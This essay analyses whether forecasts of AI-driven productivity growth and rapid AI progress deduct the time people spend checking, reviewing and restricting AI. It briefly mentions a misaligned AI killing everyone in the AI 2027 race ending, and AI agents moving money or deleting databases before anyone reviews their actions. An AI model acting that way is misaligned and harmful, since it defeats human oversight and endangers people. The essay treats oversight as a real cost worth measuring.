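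The logarithm makes the estimate very sensitive to uncounted minutes of work. In one of Anthropic's examples, users finished curriculum development work in 11 minutes that Claude estimated would otherwise take 4.5 hours. If a teacher then spent half an hour reading the new curriculum, the time saved would fall by only 12%, from 259 minutes to 229, but the logarithmic gain would fall by about 41%, from 3.2 to 1.9.

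Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual hours. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual hours, against 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, even though Claude saw only a title and a short description. However, the test covered only how long the work takes people without AI, and any checking would be part of the time with AI. Anthropic noted that randomised trials had mostly found smaller savings, of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and that one had found a loss of time.

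### The revision of January 2026

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) revisited the estimate in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, using a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Both datasets again gave 1.8 points a year. The researchers then raised the objection that workers who must validate AI output will gain less than the raw savings.

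Anthropic multiplied the gain on each task by Claude's success rate on it, which cut the productivity estimate to 1.2 points for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, fits the API figure better than the Claude.ai figure, which fell by a third.

The adjustment accounts for failures but not for review. If Claude's success rate rose to 100%, the method would restore the full 1.8 points, even if people still spent an hour reading every result. Appel and colleagues say in a note that the scaling makes sense if workers use AI only on the parts of a task where it works. Workers who could always identify those parts in advance would have little need to check the results.

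It also makes a lenient assumption about failures. Suppose a 60-minute task takes 12 minutes with AI, AI succeeds two times in three, and someone redoes each failure by hand. The average time is 12 + 60 ÷ 3, or 32 minutes. The logarithmic gain is then 0.63, which would reduce 1.8 points to about 0.7. Multiplying the failure-free gain of 1.61 by two thirds instead gives 1.07, which implies an average time of about 20 minutes. The actual average may lie between the two, because users can often rescue part of a failed attempt.

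Claude judged its own success from the transcripts, so an error that a client noticed a week later would probably not have counted as a failure. On API work, success fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. Users also chose which tasks to bring to Claude, and if they avoided work they expected it to fail at, these rates would overstate its success across the economy as a whole.

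Appel and colleagues made a further cut for bottlenecks, the parts of a job that AI does not speed up. A teacher may prepare lessons faster but still spend as long in the classroom. The size of this effect depends on how easily workers can shift their time towards the tasks that AI does well:

| How easily tasks replace one another | Before adjusting for success (points a year) | After adjusting for success (points a year) |
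|---|---|---|
| As easily as in the original estimate | 1.8 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Half as easily | 0.7–0.9 | 0.6–0.8 |

When tasks replace one another more easily than in the original estimate, the gain rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points before any adjustment for success.

The bottleneck adjustment captures one part of the oversight problem. Many jobs already involve supervising or approving other people's work, and these tasks limit the gain if AI does not speed them up. But the calculation keeps the time spent on them at its present level, so it would miss the additional review at a company like the one He and colleagues studied, where each reviewer faced twice as many code changes.

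The choice of which tasks to count affected the result more than either adjustment. Appel and colleagues counted only tasks with at least 200 observations, because that threshold reproduced the original estimate of 1.8 points a year. Lowering the threshold to 15 would have raised the result to about 5 points. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence that 1.8 is right.

### What checking could do to the estimate

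Anthropic's method makes it easy to test how much review time might matter. The following figures are illustrative. They assume that AI saves 80% on every task it helps with and that checking then adds back a fixed share of the original time:

| Checking, as a share of the original time | Total time with AI, as a share of the original | Logarithmic gain | Growth added (points a year) | Growth added if the mix of tasks stays the same (points a year) |
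|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1.61 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 30% | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 40% | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 27% (as in GDPval) | 47% | 0.76 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six minutes of checking on a one-hour task would remove a quarter of the forecast gain, and twelve minutes would remove more than two fifths. Nobody has measured what share of task time checking would take for the conversations Anthropic used. A brainstorming session may need no checking, while a contract may need more than 27%.

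The last column uses a different assumption about what people do with the time they save. The logarithmic method implies that they do much more of the work that now takes less time. If they instead did every task as often as before, saving 80% of the time on 11% of the work would free only about 9% of their time. Checking would also matter less, because the unchanged 89% would limit the gain, as in Amdahl's law. This also explains why the success adjustment took off only about 0.1 points once Appel and colleagues had allowed for bottlenecks.

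A forecaster who subtracts both failures and review has to count them separately. In the example of the one-hour task, redoing failures brought the average to 32 minutes, and six minutes of reading would bring it to 38, making the forecast about 0.5 points a year. The deduction is fair if the six minutes include only reading. But if they came from a survey such as Workday's, which covered correcting and rewriting as well as checking, the calculation would subtract repairs twice.

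### Forecasts built on studies of workers

Acemoglu's estimates of savings from AI come from studies of workers, so they already account for most of the checking that users do. He deducts nothing for review by colleagues, monitoring, or limits on what AI may do.

However, Acemoglu does lower his estimate from 0.66% to less than 0.53% to allow for tasks that are harder for AI to learn. He argues that the early studies covered easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success. He expects smaller savings on tasks that depend on context and have no such measure. People also find AI's work hardest to check on these tasks. The reduction reflects weaker AI performance rather than longer review, but the two are likely to go together.

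The OECD has a higher estimate. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, multiply the saving on a task by the share of tasks exposed to AI and the share of firms that use AI in their core business. They expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain over ten years, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, which have fewer of the office-based services that AI affects most.

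Their 30% saving is the average of the three most precisely estimated effects from studies of workers. They call this conservative, since experiments may have tested AI where it works best. The saving already accounts for the workers' own checking, but they do not mention deducting checking by anyone else.

Limits on AI could affect the OECD estimate by changing the adoption rate it assumes. Filippucci and colleagues expect between 30% and about 60% of US firms to use AI intensively by 2034, and they model the fastest path on the spread of mobile phones. That path implies that safety rules and approval procedures will slow AI no more than similar obstacles slowed phones. If oversight held adoption at 45% instead of 60%, the top estimate would fall from 1.3 points to about 1.0.

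*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) gives the forecast of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The forecast follows Acemoglu's method but counts 40% of the economy as exposed instead of 20%, mainly because it includes tasks of which AI could do between half and nine tenths. Arnon expects TFP and GDP to be 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. In the forecast, labour savings start at 25% and rise to 40% over the coming decades.

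The exposure ratings behind this forecast assume that little oversight is necessary. Arnon writes that AI could do 90% to 99% of the work in more than a quarter of US employment with "minimal oversight". The ratings are judgements about AI's capability and do not measure how much checking an employer would want. Arnon also warns that the forecast leaves out any fall in product quality, so it includes neither the cost of catching additional errors nor the harm from missing them.

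The 25% saving is a rough average of seven studies that measured different things. In one, people who had AI help with their résumés were 8% more likely to be hired, which is not a saving in labour costs. The average leaves out METR's first trial, which came out two months before the forecast and found a 19% slowdown. Including it as an eighth result would reduce the average to about 20%, and the forecast for 2035 from 1.5% to about 1.2%. That would give a lot of weight to 16 developers using early-2025 tools, but the other studies are older or equally narrow.

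### Commercial and official forecasts

Goldman Sachs and McKinsey published the best-known commercial forecasts in 2023. Goldman Sachs expected AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the ten years after wide adoption. McKinsey expected generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.6 points a year up to 2040. Both started from judgements about which work AI could do, and neither company reported deducting oversight costs from its headline figure.

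The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects much less. In February 2026 it assumed that investment in AI and its use would raise annual TFP growth by 0.1 percentage points over the next decade, according to *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* by the think tank Third Way. That adds up to about 1%, between Acemoglu's estimate and Penn Wharton's. Third Way does not report how the CBO treated oversight. If the CBO left it out, the effect on the budget would be small, since deducting a quarter of the gain would lower annual growth by only 0.025 points.

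Some forecasters don't model individual tasks. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a Yale team's scenario in which productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the past decade. The team took the 2.5% figure from a survey of economists, technologists and others. Some respondents may have allowed for slow reviews and cautious employers, but readers can't tell from a single growth rate what they subtracted.

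| Forecast | Headline figure | Source of task savings | User's own checking | Other people's review | Monitoring and limits on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP up 0.66% over ten years | Studies of workers (27% of labour cost) | Mostly included | No deduction | No deduction |
| OECD: Filippucci and colleagues | US labour productivity growth up 0.4–1.3 points a year | Three studies of workers (30%) | Mostly included | No deduction | No separate deduction |
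| Penn Wharton: Arnon | TFP and GDP up 1.5% by 2035 | Seven studies (25%, rising to 40%) | Mostly included | No deduction | No deduction |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | US labour productivity growth up 1.8 points a year | Claude's estimates from conversations (80%) | At most the part inside the conversation | No deduction | No deduction |
| Appel and colleagues, January 2026 | 1.0–1.2 points a year, or 0.6–0.8 with bottlenecks | Similar estimates, scaled by success rate | At most the part inside the conversation | No deduction | No deduction |
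| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US labour productivity growth up about 1.5 points a year | Judgements of what AI can do, and studies of early adopters | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| McKinsey, 2023 | Labour productivity growth up 0.1–0.6 points a year | Judgements of what AI can do | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| CBO, reported by Third Way | TFP growth up 0.1 points a year | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
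| Yale scenario, reported by Axios | Productivity growth of 2.5% a year | None; a survey of predictions | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

The headline figures are not directly comparable because some measure labour productivity and others measure TFP. Labour productivity also rises when firms respond to AI by investing in more equipment, so the same forecast gives a higher number for labour productivity than for TFP. *Miracle or Myth*, an earlier OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth, which corresponds to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. Anthropic's 1.8 points of labour productivity growth correspond to about 1.1 points of TFP growth.

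Forecasts based on studies of workers come closer to measuring a net gain than Anthropic's does, but any oversight they omit would reduce them by a larger proportion. Suppose review by colleagues and monitoring together take 5% of a task's original time, a figure no study has measured across the economy. Penn Wharton's saving would fall from 25% to 20%, and its forecast for 2035 would fall by a fifth. Anthropic's saving would fall from 80% to 75%, and its forecast would fall by about a seventh, from 1.8 points to 1.55.

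### Frey's argument that checking will hold AI back

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, makes the strongest claim about these missing costs. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), he predicts that AI will add less to productivity than computers did in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when US output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year.

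His reason is that computers and AI automate different things. Computers made it faster to calculate and to find, store and send information. A spreadsheet could contain a wrong input, but it did not get the arithmetic wrong, and a document found online was the same as the one on a library shelf. AI produces the writing, code or analysis itself, and can be wrong in ways that look convincing. Whoever is responsible for the result must therefore check it, which requires the same expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls the time this takes the "verification tax".

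Frey gives the example of Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, which filed an emergency court motion containing invented citations and other AI errors. The firm's own reviewers missed the mistakes, and the opposing lawyers found them. Frey expects agents to make errors more damaging, since an agent can move money or delete a database before anyone has read what it did.

Studies of workers fit the pattern Frey expects. AI helped customer support staff, whose answers are standardised and easy to judge, but slowed METR's experienced developers, who had to review and correct code for large projects. Frey also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimate that US labour productivity had grown by only 0.2% in a year, excluding the effect of people and machines working harder. Slow adoption would have the same effect as time spent checking, so that figure cannot show that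 checking is to blame.

Frey does not estimate the size of the verification tax, but Anthropic's method can be used to calculate how large it would have to be to keep productivity growth below 3%. US labour productivity has grown by about 1.8% a year since 2019, so AI would need to add about 1.2 points to reach 3%. Starting from Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points, AI would fall short if checking took more than about 14% of the original time on each task. This calculation favours AI because it assumes universal adoption and no bottlenecks. The other task-based forecasts that report annual labour productivity growth leave less room for checking. Even the OECD's top estimate of 1.3 points would barely be enough, and the rest of its range falls short without any further deduction. Frey could therefore be right about the outcome even if checking is a minor cause.

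Economists who rely on studies of workers can also reply that the savings they use already account for the workers' own checking. This doesn't apply to Anthropic's estimate, and it covers only the checking that workers chose to do, which was too little at the law firm.

Another objection is that better models will need less checking. Appel and colleagues expect AI to become more reliable on long tasks. But higher reliability mainly reduces the time people spend redoing AI's work, not the time they spend reading it, and Frey argues that people will have reason to remain careful as agents take actions with larger consequences.

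Organisations can lower the cost of checking without waiting for better models. Frey wants records that show where each claim came from, logs of what agents did, and clear standards for how much care is enough. A federal judge in Texas already requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted text with traditional legal research. Such rules add work at first, but good records could save a reviewer from reconstructing an agent's reasoning. Frey expects these rules and records to develop much more slowly than the models.

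Frey's prediction also depends on organisations continuing to check AI output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, more code skipped human review as output doubled. If many firms did the same, measured productivity could grow faster than Frey expects, and official statistics would record the additional output long before the damage from uncaught errors.

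## Whether forecasts of rapid AI progress deduct oversight

Some forecasters expect AI to have its largest effect by speeding up AI research. Better models speed up the research that produces the next models, which speed it up further, a process often called recursive self-improvement. Any step that stays at human speed then slows every later round of research. Forecasters of rapid AI progress seldom deduct ongoing oversight from the gains they predict. They more often treat it as a choice that companies or governments might make in an alternative scenario.

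### What human review does to research speed

Suppose AI does 90% of the work in a research process twenty times as fast as people did, and people still review the other 10% at their old speed. By Amdahl's law, the whole process runs 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 20), or about 6.9, times as fast. If human review is cut in half and AI does the freed 5% at its own speed, the process runs 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 ÷ 20), or about 10.3, times as fast.

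To see what this does to a date, suppose a milestone is ten years of research away at the old pace, and the faster research starts in January 2027:

| Share of the old working time that stays with human reviewers | Overall speed-up | Time to the milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 6 months | July 2027 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 12 months | December 2027 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 17 months | June 2028 |
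| 20% | 4.2 | 29 months | May 2029 |

Review at 10% moves the date by more than eleven months. If the milestone were only two years away at the old pace of research, the same review would move the date by a little over two months.

If AI did its 90% of the work 200 times as fast instead of 20 times, the whole process would run only 9.6 times as fast. A feedback loop that depends on each model making research much faster would therefore lose most of its effect unless review also got faster.

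The calculation assumes that work stops while the reviewer reads. If AI works on one project while a person reviews another, the same staff can finish ten times as many projects. The company can also hire more reviewers. But parallel work brings a milestone closer only if the projects don't depend on one another. A team that needs last week's result to design this week's experiment still has to wait for the review.

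Other slow steps make the delay from review a smaller share of the total. If experiments that wait for computing power take another 20% of the time at the old speed, review still adds eleven months, but the date without review is already more than two years away. The calculation also leaves out the time review saves when it catches a false result before a team spends months building on it.

### *AI 2027* and its slowdown ending

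The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI agents at a fictional company, OpenBrain, take over coding and then research, and by mid-2027 they have made the company's algorithmic progress ten times as fast. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a co-author of the scenario, explains that this would speed up overall AI progress only fivefold if computing power stayed constant, because about half of past progress came from better algorithms.

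The scenario includes oversight but gives no separate figure for the time it takes. In one footnote, people at first refuse to let AI agents buy things without approval. Over the next few years, automatic approval of small purchases becomes normal as the agents prove reliable. The productivity lost to restricting the agents' autonomy therefore falls without anyone having to develop better controls.

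The two endings differ in whether AI development is deliberately restrained. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues development, and a misaligned AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the US government concentrates computing power in one project and brings in outside oversight. Researchers switch to a design that keeps the AI's reasoning readable, so they can catch misalignment as it develops. The merged project also has more computing power, which makes up for some of the lost speed. The slowdown ending shows that restraint could change the outcome, but it can't be used to estimate how many months a given amount of review would delay development.

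The scenario also assumes some security work that real companies have not finished. By mid-2026 OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) compared the scenario with events. They doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached that level of security, since neither was secure against current AI agents. They judged that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Finishing the security work could slow the companies down.

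### Dates that assume no restraint

The August update mainly forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version of the forecast uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)).

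Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. That requires about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in spring 2028.

The forecast has no variable for oversight, but its productivity estimates already include some. They draw on surveys of Anthropic's staff and on METR's trials of developers, and people who report how much faster they work with AI have probably allowed for at least some of the time they spend checking its output. The estimates don't include any oversight that companies add later.

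The effect of such an addition depends on whether it removes a share of the uplift or takes a fixed amount of time. If new controls took away a fifth of the uplift above one, the formula's date would move by only 1.6 months, because exponential growth soon makes up the loss. But if people always had to spend 5% of the time the work took without AI on review, uplift could never reach 20, however good the models became. An AI might then be able to do all the coding alone without the uplift trend showing it.

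Halstead suggests that the trend could slow if judgement and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill and become the main limit on uplift. Poor judgement and misalignment already hold uplift back, so the trend should include their effect so far.

In August, Lifland and his co-authors also settled what their dates meant. Their published notes had implied that the dates were adjusted for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but the forecasters had given this little thought, and some of them had assumed no adjustment. They now forecast what would happen if AI development went "as fast as is technically feasible", which they considered more informative than guessing how likely each degree of slowdown was.

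Three months later, the forecast dates moved much closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

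Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated for 11 weeks and found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

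The measured acceleration of 1.9 is closer to a net gain than most numbers in this field, because human researchers still controlled the work and the year included Anthropic's month-long freeze on changes to its training environments. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the measured acceleration. Oversight may explain some of that gap, but so may limited computing power and people's tendency to overestimate how much AI helps them.

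Extending the measured trend into 2027 therefore assumes that oversight will take no larger a share of the time than in 2026. That may be wrong, since Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that monitoring and securing AI systems will matter much more if those systems can build their own successors. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the most aggressive extrapolation, in which superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds. The acceleration would compound less if review stayed at human speed.

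Companies have already planned some restraint, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps to develop the next one. METR reports that three internal models finished training between July and October, or roughly one every five or six weeks. If all work stopped during each wait, a milestone twelve months away would take about sixteen months to reach. The true delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

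The AI Futures Project studies longer delays separately from its forecasts. The August version of its model simulates training runs, so users can estimate the effect of a policy that cuts the computing power available for training. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes several such policies, including a temporary ban on improving frontier models, during which companies might have to use all their computing power to serve users. In its *AI 2040* scenario, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction", the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

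### Growth models

Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, covers the whole economy but has no separate term for human review, security limits or deliberate delay. In the model, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. With enough computing power, AI can do every task, and growth becomes very fast.

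A user could still account for some oversight by changing GATE's other inputs. If monitoring raised the computing needed to run AI labour by 20%, the dates would hardly change while computing power grows at its recent pace. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, and at that rate it grows by 20% in less than two months. A rule that permanently reserved some tasks for humans would matter far more, because the model could then never reach full automation.

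Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) examined that case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, the economy needs many kinds of task, and doing more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. As machines take over some tasks, the tasks that are hard to automate come to limit growth, even if they are a small part of the economy.

How tight the limit is depends on how easily tasks replace one another. Let people do a share s of the work at the old speed while AI does the rest k times as fast. If tasks cannot replace one another at all, Amdahl's law applies. In a middle case (an elasticity of substitution of one half), and if workers can move freely between tasks, output rises by a factor of

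(s + (1 − s) ÷ √k)⁻².

With 10% of the work left to people and AI twenty times as fast, that gives 11 instead of 6.9. The maximum, with infinitely fast AI, is 100 instead of 10. In research, a laboratory can often make up for limited review by running more experiments if they are cheap and their results are clear, but extra experiments are a poor substitute for a decision on whether a new model is safe to use.

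In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists, including METR's Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, break the feedback into separate effects and ask whether it is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. The most uncertain effect is how much an increase in AI's abilities speeds up the search for better algorithms. Cunningham and Whitfill summarise the paper in a METR note, *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

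Cunningham and Whitfill list several reasons why an acceleration might not last: shortages of data, of computing power for training or running AI, or of experiments, and AI skills that don't carry over from particular algorithms or from research to other work. They find none of these overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Their list does not include human review or deliberate delay. They are least sure how far improvements in AI speed up research, and review would fit naturally there because it limits that effect. They call their numerical estimates a loose first draft and ask AI companies to publish more data. Records of how long researchers spend reviewing AI's work would help to estimate the effect of review.

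| Forecast or model | What produces the acceleration | Human review and security limits | Deliberate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI takes over coding, then research | Part of the story, with no separate deduction | One of two endings |
| AI Futures Project's 2026 updates | AI speeds up coding and research by a growing factor | Present levels partly included through the data | Left out of the dates, studied separately |
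| GATE | Investment in computing lets AI do more tasks | No separate term | No separate term |
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | Machines take over more tasks | Review can count as a task that resists automation | No separate term |
| Cunningham, Whitfill and colleagues | Better AI finds better algorithms faster | Not among the brakes in the authors' note | Not among the brakes in the authors' note |

### Whether leaving oversight out is a mistake

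One view is that these forecasts describe what is possible, so they should leave restraint out. A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. If forecasters assumed that governments would act, their later dates could make action look unnecessary. Lifland and colleagues use their forecast this way, predicting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down and then urging companies to pause or slow down to prevent it. In an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland also gives a modest reason for writing the original scenario, that few good ones had tried to follow events all the way through.

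The opposing view is that most readers take a date as a prediction. The headline of the Irish Examiner's report on one revision of the forecast, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reads like a change to a timetable. *AI 2027* invited this reading by stating that its goal was "predictive accuracy". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author suggested treating it as a scenario faster than about 80% of the possibilities. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

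A reader who drops the condition has to assume either that companies can supervise AI researchers without losing time or that they let the systems run unchecked. If supervision turns out to slow the work substantially, the first assumption makes the forecast date too early. The second may give the right date, but it describes a much more dangerous world.

The first view is right about pauses and other deliberate delays, as long as the date is stated with its condition. It is weaker for everyday review that catches faulty experiments. Skipping that review would slow the research down, so even a forecast of what is technically feasible should deduct the time it takes. Only review done purely for safety belongs with the restraint that the forecasters set aside, and the phrase "as fast as is technically feasible" doesn't make clear which review that is.

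The error from omitting oversight may also be smaller than other errors in these forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Lifland's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. Both changes are several times larger than the eleven months that review adds in the research example.

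Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasts start from an inflated view of what AI can do. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real research is messier. He reports that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time in the company's own work grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. His objection overlaps with the one about oversight, because tasks that a computer can mark also need the least human review.

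The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 but puts the chance below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility, and he points out that collective action by companies or governments would lengthen the timelines. He wants plans that would work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. Forecasters could make such planning easier by publishing a second date that assumes a stated share of human review and a stated wait before each new model goes into use.
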